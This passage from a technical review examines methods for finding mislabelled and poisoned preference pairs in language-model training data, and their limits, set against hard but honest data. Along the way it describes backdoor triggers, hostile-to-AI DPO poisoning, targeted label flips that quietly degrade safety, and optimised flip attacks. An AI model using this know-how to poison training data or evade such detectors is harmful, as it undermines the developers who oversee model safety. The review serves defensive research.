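The hardest 10% beat a random 10% every time, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Compared with the full dataset, the hardest 10% gave a better reward model only for SHP. Their DPO results were about equal to the full dataset's for two datasets and better for the other two.

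The two recommendations look contradictory because the pairs with the lowest margins also have the highest DPO losses. Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with margins near zero are the most informative, but their selection starts with the most negative margins, where the scoring model prefers the response labelled as rejected. If both groups used the same scoring model, Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues delete first.

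However, they used different scoring models. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so it had learned that dataset's patterns. In SHP, for example, such a model could learn that jokes often get upvotes, which would make pairs in which a joke wins easy for it. The same pairs might be hard for a model tuned on other data.

The results on reasoning suggest that the two groups selected different pairs. In three of the four datasets, the reward models of Qi and colleagues did worse on reasoning questions when trained on the hardest 10% of pairs than on a random 10%. With RLHFlow, accuracy was 69.9% with the hardest pairs and 75.6% with the random ones. Gao and colleagues found maths among their difficult pairs, so if Qi and colleagues had selected similar pairs, training on the hardest ones should have helped with reasoning.

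They also asked different questions. Gao and colleagues tested whether adding difficult pairs to easy ones does harm, whereas Qi and colleagues tested whether difficult pairs alone teach more than the same number of random ones, so their findings can both be true. Qi and colleagues report that their method did better than one they attribute to Gao and colleagues. That comparison doesn't settle the matter, because they describe the attributed method as choosing pairs with wide margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues choose them, and they kept 10% of the pairs instead of 50%.

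Wrong labels may explain some of the remaining difference. If most of the hardest 10% had wrong labels, training on them should have given worse results than training on random pairs, but it gave better results. Mislabelling may matter more in the hardest 5% of SHP, about 19,000 pairs, where wrong labels would be most common. Training on these pairs gave a reward-model accuracy of only 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%. Qi and colleagues didn't test a random 5%, so the smaller amount of data could also be responsible.

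### Two reward models that filter each other's data

The selection methods above score each pair before the final training run. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) instead looked at losses during training. They trained a reward model on about 17,000 HH-RLHF dialogues for several epochs and calculated the mean and variance of each pair's loss. They called the half with the lowest mean loss robust, the half with the highest mean loss non-robust, and the half with the highest variance ambiguous, so every ambiguous pair is also either robust or non-robust.

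To compare the groups, they trained a reward model on each and used it to tune a language model with PPO. GPT-4 then compared the answers with baseline answers from the fine-tuning stage. On harmlessness prompts, the language model won 64% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on the robust pairs, 40% with the full dataset, 34% with the non-robust pairs and 23% with the ambiguous ones. The non-robust pairs probably weren't mostly mislabelled, because the language model tuned with them lost only 20% of its comparisons on these prompts, fewer than it won. On helpfulness prompts, that model lost more often than it won.

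Some of the non-robust pairs look just like poisoned pairs. In one from the ordinary HH-RLHF data, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery. The chosen answer explains how to break in, and the rejected answer declines to help. The ambiguous examples are milder. In one, both answers give reasonable advice about homemade pizza, but the chosen one begins by congratulating the user on an engagement.

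A reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, because it keeps the pairs that agree with them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train two models together, a method they call Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). In each batch, each model selects the 70% to 80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. Both models also start each epoch with the pairs that have the widest margins.

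When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the HH-RLHF labels at random, CRM scored 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training and 67.6% for a single model that filtered its own batches. With another base model, training with CRM took 2.2 times as long as training one reward model of the same size.

CRM's advantage at finding the flipped labels was smaller. Zhang and colleagues flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss in the final model. Of these, 83% were flipped when the model was CRM and 78% when it was an ordinary reward model. Since 40% of all pairs were flipped, these figures imply false positive rates of about 11% and 15%. With the same error rates and only 1% of labels flipped, about 7% of CRM's flags would be correct. A cleaner dataset would probably produce a better reward model and fewer false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test detection with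 so few flipped labels. They also used only the final loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variance of the loss helps to find flips.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 instead of removing pairs. In its method, PACMR-DPO, a small network computes the weight from the pair's margin and the sum of its two scores. The network learns weights that keep the language model's rankings stable when software translates the prompt into Chinese and back. The method needs no trusted labels.

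They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, after flipping some labels at random. The table shows the average weights. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the flipped pairs' share of the total weight. If every pair had the same weight, this share would equal the flip rate.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Flipped pairs' share of the weight |
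|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% |
| HH | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% |
| HH | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HH | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% |

When 40% of the preference labels in HH are flipped, the weights of the flipped and unflipped pairs have nearly the same distribution, and the flipped pairs lose almost none of their influence. Qu and colleagues suggest that one epoch may be too short for the network to separate the two groups.

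Their analysis of the loss offers another explanation. Suppose everyone agrees on the right label for every pair, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the recorded labels is flipped at random. The margin in favour of the better answer that minimises the expected DPO loss is

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The margin $m^*$ is 1.39 with 20% flips, 0.85 with 30% and 0.41 with 40%. An unflipped pair has margin $m^*$ and a flipped pair has $-m^*$, so the two groups move closer together as the flip rate approaches one half. Subtle pairs add variation, which can easily hide a small difference.

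A method can produce a better final model without being better at detecting flipped pairs. With 40% of the pairs in HH flipped, GPT-5.1 chose PACMR-DPO's answers over ordinary DPO's more often than the reverse, by 24 percentage points, yet the weights used to train the PACMR-DPO model hardly distinguished flipped pairs from unflipped ones.

### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, gives each pair clean, flip and tie weights that add up to one. The clean part of the loss trains the model towards the recorded label, the flip part trains it towards the opposite label, and the tie part shrinks the margin. Training starts with ordinary DPO because early margins contain little information, and the corrections are phased in gradually.

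PLC-DPO standardises each margin against a running average, so the weights don't depend on the scale of the margins, but this can penalise hard pairs. If the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 gets a standardised value of −1.5. PLC-DPO treats this as evidence of a flipped label, even though the model's ranking of the pair agrees with the label.

This may be one reason why the flip weight was high even when there were few flips. It averaged 0.27 with 5% of the labels corrupted and 0.47 with 30%. The weight rises with corruption, but it is a poor estimate of the share of wrong labels. Some of the excess could also come from natural errors in the data.

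With 20% corruption, the flip weight identified corrupted pairs with an AUC of 0.73, so an uncorrupted pair would get a higher weight than a corrupted one about 27% of the time. On data without added flips, it predicted disagreement between the recorded label and an independent reward model with an AUC of 0.78. A high flip weight therefore seems to mean that models tend to predict the opposite label, which can happen whether the label was flipped or is honest but unusual.

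### When people disagree

Cho and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, to test whether the tie weight reflects disagreement among people. The tie weight averaged 0.081 for pairs on which the labellers were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they diverged and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie. The order is as expected, but the differences are so small that it is doubtful the weight could identify individual disputed pairs.

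One likely reason is that PLC-DPO looks for ties near the average margin, while *Diverging Preferences* found that disputed pairs often have wide margins. A model trained on one label per pair can become confident about a question on which people disagree.

Honest disagreement can produce the same margins as random flips. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, and a dataset contains many similar pairs with one label each. The best-fitting margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It would be the same if everyone agreed but random errors had flipped 40% of the labels. In both cases, the pairs with the less common label have a margin of −0.41.

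Disputed pairs could also greatly outnumber mistakes. If 30% of the pairs in a dataset split people 70 to 30, and one labeller judges each pair, about 9% of all labels will go against the majority without anyone making a mistake. If accidental flips affect another 1% of labels, a filter that finds every label against the majority will catch about nine honest minority views for each mistake. Asking more people to judge the flagged pairs would help, because they should not repeat an accidental flip but should still disagree about a disputed pair.

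Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, as did Qu and colleagues. Cho and colleagues call their flips "hard-pair corruption" in one test of the weights, so those flips may have fallen mainly on difficult pairs, but no attacker chose them to plant a behaviour. Random flips keep a high loss because they contradict similar honest pairs, but a trigger removes much of that contradiction. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment, most of the wide-margin poison ended up among the pairs with the lowest loss. CRM would select such pairs for training, and PLC-DPO would mostly treat them as clean.

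## Detection experiments on poisoned language-model training data

Language models fit planted examples closely, and after training these examples often have a lower loss than legitimate ones. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 identified planted examples or biased labels by their gradients. But most of this work used supervised fine-tuning data instead of preference pairs, and hardly any compared planted examples with legitimate ones chosen for their difficulty.

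### Well-fitted pairs and weak attacks

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* mixed preference pairs hostile to AI into HH-RLHF for a DPO experiment, and measured the same poisoned pairs before and after training. The table gives the share of poisoned training pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the other answer, and the share of new prompts about AI to which the model gave a hostile answer.

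| Model | Pairs ranked as intended, before | Pairs ranked as intended, after | Hostile answers, before | Hostile answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

These rankings compare the two answers' log-probabilities directly, without the reference model. If the reference was the starting model, as is usual, every pair whose ranking reversed must have a positive DPO margin and a loss below 0.69. That applies to at least 92% of the poisoned pairs for Pythia and 98% for Qwen. The results include no such figures for honest pairs. They also include none for checkpoints during the run, so they don't show whether the models learned the poison early or late.

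Qwen fitted slightly more of the poisoned pairs than Pythia did, yet it gave hostile answers less than a quarter as often. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hostile answer starts with a log-probability of −120 and the neutral one with −100, and DPO moves them to −125 and −150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is

$$m = 0.1\,\bigl((-125+120)-(-150+100)\bigr) = 4.5,$$

which gives a loss of about 0.01. The model now ranks the pair as the attacker wants, but the hostile answer is about 150 times less probable than before training. When the model writes its own answer, it also has countless alternatives to these two, and most of them aren't hostile.

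Poor generalisation could also explain these results. The rankings come from training pairs, while the hostile answers come from new prompts, so a model that had only memorised the pairs would also show a gap. Ranking new poisoned pairs, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did with reward models, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A detector can find poisoned pairs without stopping the attack. It could find thousands of well-fitted pairs that do little harm, or miss the few that cause most of it. A good test therefore requires retraining the model without the flagged pairs and measuring the attack again.

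### Low loss after supervised fine-tuning

The same study tested a loss filter on supervised fine-tuning data. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless requests on sensitive topics. Between 2% and 10% of the data was poisoned. After two epochs of training, the filter ranked the poisoned examples and an equal number of clean ones by loss, with high loss taken as a sign of poisoning.

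The study reports AUROC, another name for AUC. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the detector ranked every clean example as more suspicious than every poisoned one. The filter scored 0.029 on the first task and 0.000 on the other two. A filter for low loss would therefore have scored 0.971 on the first task and a perfect 1.000 on the others.

The poison was unusually easy to learn in all three tasks, though. In the multiple-choice task, the planted answer was always the text of option A, so a model that had learned the trigger could predict the answer without knowing the subject. In the third task, the planted answers were direct refusals, which tend to resemble one another, while the clean examples had helpful answers. The comparison set was not selected to include legitimate examples that are just as predictable, such as appropriate refusals of dangerous requests. A low-loss filter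 would probably flag many of those.

Low loss was a much weaker sign of poisoning in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment on preference pairs, where it missed most of the poisoned pairs when the pairs to poison were chosen at random. The near-perfect detection scores from supervised fine-tuning therefore don't necessarily carry over to preference data.

### The spread of an example's gradient

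Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for poison before fine-tuning begins, using the gradient that each example produces in the untuned model. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the model's last weight matrix, which turns internal activations into scores for each possible next token. To save time, keep only the first eighth of the rows and columns.
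2. Find the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$ of this smaller matrix. Each measures how strongly the gradient acts along one independent direction.
3. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_j$, and compute the normalised spectral entropy
$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j\log p_j.$$
It is 0 when a single direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong.
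4. Plot the distribution of $\bar H$ over the dataset. If it has two peaks, put the threshold in the valley between them, and otherwise use 0.7.
5. Delete every example above the threshold and fine-tune on the rest.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example must both preserve the ordinary task and link the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. They tested GradSentry against four attacks on four question-answering datasets with Llama-2-7B, poisoning 10% of the data. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words scattered over several parts of the input, and a biblical writing style. GradSentry detected every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. It also detected all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%.

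False alarms depended heavily on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, the reported F1 scores imply that at most about 5% of the deleted examples were clean. On WebQA, which has about 3,400 questions, 42% to 47% of the deleted examples were clean, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 8% to 10%. When WebQA contained no poison at all, GradSentry still deleted 10.6% of it. If 1% of the data were poisoned and the false positive rate stayed at 9%, about one deletion in ten would be correct.

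The score may also measure the length of the answer rather than poisoning. The gradient of the last weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one new direction. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in supervised fine-tuning, a six-token answer has at most six non-zero singular values. Its entropy can't exceed $\log 6/\log 16 = 0.65$, so it always falls below the default threshold of 0.7 and passes. Clean answers to factual questions are often just a name or a date, while every planted answer contained the same invitation to click a malicious link for more information. The tests included no group of clean examples with long answers or links, the obvious hard negatives.

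Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker put bland instructions before the question and kept 50% or 70% of the honest answer in front of the link. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. But the link text stayed the same, so these changes would not help the attacker if the score mainly reflects length. They left attacks that directly minimise the entropy for future work.

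GradSentry can't tell a preference pair with flipped labels from the original under any given model. Let $\nabla m$ be the gradient of the pair's margin with respect to the last weight matrix. Swapping the labels only changes the constant in front of $\nabla m$, from $-\sigma(-m)$ to $+\sigma(m)$, so the singular values keep the same proportions and the entropy $\bar H$ is identical. GradSentry might still detect a trigger or an unusual answer, but long answers could give nearly every pair a high entropy. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on supervised fine-tuning.

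### Closely matched honest examples

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of difficult negatives. It uses 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Earlier work had found that training on the insecure code makes some models behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to programming.

Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that others had trained on the insecure code. They computed a compressed gradient for each answer and each code example, using only the last four blocks of the network. A code example's score was the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers. The score separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model.

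These scores are well below the near-perfect ones above, which suggests that detection scores depend heavily on which negatives are used. Even these lower scores may overstate what a defender could achieve. The models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and that difference alone could affect the gradients. A model trained on a poisoned dataset would have seen both. The defender would also need examples of the harmful behaviour to compare against, and these would be hard to obtain if the behaviour had a hidden trigger.

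The score also flags data that no one poisoned. Reddy and colleagues applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of about 939,000 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick with adversarial prompts. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and records of failed tool use. Unpoisoned examples can thus weaken a model's safety, so a matching gradient is poor evidence of an attacker.

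### Looking for poison in the finished weights

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the whole model changed instead of scoring individual examples. Its method, TRACE, subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned one and compares the difference with reference runs. Some of these runs trained the model to comply with harmful requests, while others trained it to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks.

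Let $\mu_C$ be the average weight change in the harmful runs and $\mu_N$ a balanced average of the others. TRACE finds the non-negative coefficients $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_N$ for which $\gamma_C\mu_C+\gamma_N\mu_N$ comes closest to the observed change. The score is

$$s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}.$$

On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score closely tracked the share of harmful examples in the training data. Bao and colleagues also trained matched models on the same prompts in the same order, changing only the answers to harmful prompts from compliance to refusal. The score separated the compliance-trained models from the refusal-trained ones with an average AUROC of 0.988. The refusal-trained models are a kind of difficult negative, since they had seen the same harmful requests.

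Backdoors were much harder to detect. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers after the trigger "SolidGoldMagikarp", poisoning between 1% and 50% of the data. TRACE's AUROC averaged 0.232 across the four models, so it usually scored a clean model as more harmful than a backdoored one. When they added a third reference, the average weight change from 24 backdoored reference runs per model, the AUROC rose to 0.721.

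That average covers a wide range, from 0.563 for OLMo to 0.990 for Qwen, and the estimates are rough because each model had only five clean control runs. Reaching that average also took many reference runs; with eight, the AUROC was still about 0.35. The reference runs used the same trigger and dataset as the models under test, so a defender would already have to know roughly what the attack looked like. None of the clean control models were trained on unusually difficult honest data.

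Even a reliable score of this kind would not identify which examples to remove. A defender could apply it to the change between successive checkpoints and look for the part of the run that moved the model towards the backdoor. But training normally shuffles the data, so the poisoned examples would be spread over the whole run.

### How a pair affects trusted examples

Influence functions estimate how much the loss on some trusted examples would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For a training pair $d_i$ with loss $\ell_i$, the influence on the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ over trusted pairs is

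$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB. Unlike spectral entropy, influence depends on the direction of the gradient, so swapping a pair's labels reverses its sign.

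One experiment used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to simulate biased labellers rather than an attacker. In one version, 6.6% of the labels were flipped to favour the longer answer, and in another, 4.2% were flipped to favour the more flattering one. Within each version, the flips all push the model in the same direction, so they resemble an attack more than random errors do. The trusted pairs were those in which a concise or an unflattering answer was correctly preferred.

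Influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. The other numerical scores tested reached only about 0.6. One of these was the trained reward model's confidence in the recorded label, which carries the same information as the pair's final loss. The final loss in this experiment was therefore only slightly better than chance at finding coordinated flips, even after four epochs of training.

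The negatives were ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. They must have included many difficult and disputed ones, but the AUC lumps these together with the easy pairs. A check on the original, unflipped data gives a better idea of the false alarms. People reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence according to the concise trusted set, and another 100 picked at random:

| Pairs reviewed | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
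|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The flagged pairs were mislabelled more than three times as often as random ones, but over half were correctly labelled or tied. Some of the correctly labelled pairs may have been ones where the longer answer really was better, since these also conflict with a trusted set that favours short answers.

The trusted set largely determines what the method can find. Fifty trusted pairs were enough, but taking them from a different dataset lowered the AUC for length bias to 0.62. Backdoors would be harder to detect because pairs with a trigger may barely affect the model's loss on prompts without one, so their influence on a clean trusted set could be close to zero. The defender would need trusted pairs that contain the trigger or something similar.

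### Features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as a refusal or violent content. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Out of 16,384 features, they kept 32 whose activations differed strongly between chosen and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as clearly about safety. A pair scores high if the chosen answer activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected answer does.

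Shi and colleagues first used this score as an attacker would, by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. The table shows the smaller reward model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after they flipped 5% of the labels.

| Pairs flipped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Widest margins | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Highest safety score | 71.8% | 91.3% |

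The targeted flips damaged safety more than the other flips did and left chat accuracy intact, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the damage.

Shi and colleagues then used the score to clean the data. Deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Deleting 10% gave less improvement, which they attribute to the loss of rare but informative boundary cases. These are hard legitimate pairs in the sense used here.

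The main experiments did not search for the flips they planted, so they give no false positive rate. Flipping a pair changes its score from $s$ to $-s$, so the flips in the table would probably rank at the very bottom if the features stayed the same. They might not, because a defender would have to learn the features from a reward model trained on the poisoned data. Some honest pairs would also rank at the bottom, such as one where the better answer discusses a medicine's lethal dose with a worried parent and the worse one refuses.

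Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted behaviour in preference data. They used Dolci, the data collection behind *Olmo 3*, and gave 5% of the DPO prompts new pairs in which only the chosen answer showed a certain trait. The traits included overconfidence, formality and mentioning goblins. They also rewrote answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts. The resulting Llama-3.1-8B model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions.

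Bhalla and colleagues aimed to suppress the traits rather than find the pairs. They knew each trait in advance and identified the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Subtracting the trait's score from the reward, for example, made the model much less likely to learn the trait. Removing individual tokens associated with a trait worked less well for broad traits such as formality.

A separate part of the study looked for unwanted lessons that were not known in advance, but only in the ordinary Dolci data. It grouped pairs whose answers shared similar features and checked which features the chosen answers favoured within each group. The predicted changes closely matched the actual changes after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version grouped pairs by their prompts, which seems better suited to finding triggers, but its predictions were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Some of its groups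 contained only about 0.1% of the data.

One group of ordinary pairs taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and it refused fewer such requests after DPO. These pairs came from a public dataset and there was no sign that anyone had planted them, although many pairs pushing the model in the same harmful direction would normally look like an attack. A search for coordinated pairs can therefore find data worth removing without showing that it is poisoned.

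### Testing the trajectories themselves

None of these experiments followed individual poisoned preference pairs through training. The BenchDoor study compared the start of a run with its end, and Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the loss after training. To test whether forgetting events or a method like BaDLoss can distinguish poisoned pairs from hard but legitimate ones, researchers would need a preference dataset in which they know which pairs are which.

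They could start with the 42,500 harmlessness pairs of HH-RLHF and plant a backdoor in 1% of them. The honest pairs would need several labelled groups:

- pairs with a checkable right answer that models of this size often get wrong, such as the two proofs about the square root of 3;
- pairs on which several labellers disagree;
- pairs with randomly flipped labels, as many as there are poisoned ones;
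- pairs with a rare but harmless string in the prompt, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing odd text.

The researchers would train both a reward model and a DPO model, and compute every pair's margin at perhaps 40 checkpoints. That would take 1.7 million evaluations per run. They would need to repeat each run with the data in a different order, since the order affects the trajectories. A run of several epochs would show whether the signal depends on seeing each pair more than once.

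From these records they could count forgetting events, average the margins and measure each trajectory's distance from those of trusted pairs. The trusted set would also need difficult pairs. The most important result would be the false positive rate within each honest group. The final loss alone should be the baseline, because developers can get it from one pass over the data. Finally, the researchers would delete the flagged pairs, retrain, and check whether the trigger still worked and whether the model had become worse at the difficult tasks.

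## Theory: when poison and honest data cannot be told apart

If an attacker submits only preference pairs that honest labellers could equally have submitted, no analysis of the training curves can identify the poisoned pairs. Most attacks produce data that differs somewhat from honest data, and the size of that difference limits how well any detector can perform. The results below date from 2022 to 2026 and mostly concern image classifiers or simplified models of preference tuning, so they describe what is possible in principle.

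### A trigger is one more feature

A statistician who knows that honest measurements follow a bell curve can pick out corrupted ones that lie far from its center. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Without one, a backdoor trigger is another feature that predicts a label, like fur or a blue background.

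They demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Photos of cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and someone could have contributed them with no bad intent.

A backdoor can exist without an attacker. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a ball to another image can make a network trained on ImageNet classify that image as "tennis ball". Anyone who notices this can use the ball as a trigger, although the dataset contains no poisoned images.

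The same could happen with preference pairs. Suppose honest labellers mostly chose the more compliant answer when a prompt began with "For my novel". The tuned model might then comply with harmful requests that begin this way. An attacker who labelled the same prompts the same way would produce the same data.

### What each defence assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They describe four families of assumptions, each of which can fail:

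| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal activations | An attacker who knows the defence makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses a larger, natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct, so the poisoned examples still teach the ordinary task |
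| Features too common for the attacker to imitate are enough for good accuracy | The data has a long tail, so accuracy also depends on rare features |

Some defences with formal guarantees rely on the last assumption. Detectors based on training dynamics instead assume that poisoned examples have unusual trajectories. In the classifier experiments, networks learned some triggers quickly and others slowly, so it is hard to say in advance which trajectories should count as unusual.

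### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on held-out examples with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

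If the attacker plants $p$ examples, their strengths add up to the total effect of the attack:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(p)-g_\phi(0).$$

A successful attack makes this total large, so the strength must be large for at least some $k$. Khaddaj and colleagues add that if another equally common feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one instead.

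A feature's strength is measured by comparing finished models trained on different subsets of the data. It doesn't measure how early a model learns the feature within one run, so a strong feature can have an ordinary loss trajectory.

A successful attack can also look weak by this measure, and a defender can miss it, when there is so much poison that each example adds little. In one test, the researchers poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on random halves of it. Adding more poisoned images had almost no effect, presumably because the roughly 1,250 in each half were already enough. The estimated strengths identified the poisoned images with an AUC of only 0.61. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99.

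The full method worked well on CIFAR-10. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the test above), accuracy on images with the trigger was at least 83% in all eight settings. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In settings where 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Each experiment also required training 100,000 networks, which is far too many for language models.

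Rare honest features can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where one more image quickly improves accuracy on that breed. The three pairs about a rare metabolic disease could have a similar effect on a language model. The assumption only compares features with the same number of examples, so a backdoor of 200 pairs would be compared with honest topics of about 200 pairs. Some of those topics could be just as strong if the model knew little about them before training.

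### When the labels could be honest

In the earlier example of the two condolence notes, half of all labellers prefer the plain note and half prefer the warm one. Suppose an attacker takes a labelling job and always chooses the warm note in such cases. An honest labeller who prefers warm notes would give the same labels, so the two datasets would be identical. If training also started from the same weights and used the same random choices, every loss, gradient and forgetting event would be identical too. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't help the defender, who would need information from outside the training run, such as who supplied each label.

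Usually the curves of poisoned and honest pairs overlap only partly. Let $P$ be the distribution of curves for poisoned pairs and $H$ the distribution for hard legitimate pairs. A detector that scores one pair at a time flags some set $A$ of possible curves. Its true positive rate is $P(A)$, and its false positive rate on hard legitimate pairs is $H(A)$. Therefore

$$P(A)-H(A)\;\le\;\max_{B}\,\lvert P(B)-H(B)\rvert=\mathrm{TV}(P,H).$$

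The quantity on the right is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Here is an invented example with four kinds of curve:

| Loss trajectory | Poisoned pairs | Hard legitimate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Falls early | 40% | 20% |
| Falls late | 30% | 30% |
| Fluctuates | 20% | 30% |
| Stays high | 10% | 20% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. A detector that flags only early falls reaches this limit, with a true positive rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 20%. To find 90% of the poison, a detector would have to flag every pair except those whose curves stay high, including 80% of the hard legitimate pairs. With 1,000 poisoned and 5,000 hard legitimate pairs, it would make 900 correct flags and 4,000 false ones.

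Processing the curves, for example by counting forgetting events or converting them to frequencies, can't increase this distance. Recording more information, such as gradients or the prompt text, can increase it. The distance also depends on which honest pairs the poisoned pairs are compared with, and may be large for ordinary pairs but small for hard ones.

### What a flipped label does to the gradient

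Log-linear DPO allows a more exact comparison between flipped and honest pairs. In this simplified model, each answer has fixed features and training changes only their weights $\theta$. Let $d$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The margin is

$$m=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot d.$$

As explained earlier, flipping the label shifts the pair's gradient by $\beta d$ whatever the current weights are, because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$.

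*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* turns this into a method for choosing flips. The attacker picks target weights $\theta^\dagger$ and computes the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the clean loss at that point. The loss includes a regularisation term that gives it a single minimum, so training ends at $\theta^\dagger$ if the gradient there is zero. The attacker therefore needs a set $F$ of flips that cancels $g^\dagger$:

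$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta d_i=-g^\dagger.$$

If the flips cancel it only approximately, training still ends near the target. Finding the smallest such set of flips is computationally hard in general, so the paper proposes two approximate algorithms. In a test on 50 SHP pairs, the researchers chose a target that seven flips could reach, and both algorithms found exactly those seven. They did not test whether an attacker could reach an arbitrary target.

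Despite the constant shift, a flipped pair's loss and gradient can still change during training. If the model learns the original ranking from the other pairs, $m$ grows, and so do the flipped pair's loss and gradient. Many detectors look for this high loss.

However, an honest pair can have the same trajectory. After the flip, the pair's margin is

$$-\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot d=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot(-d),$$

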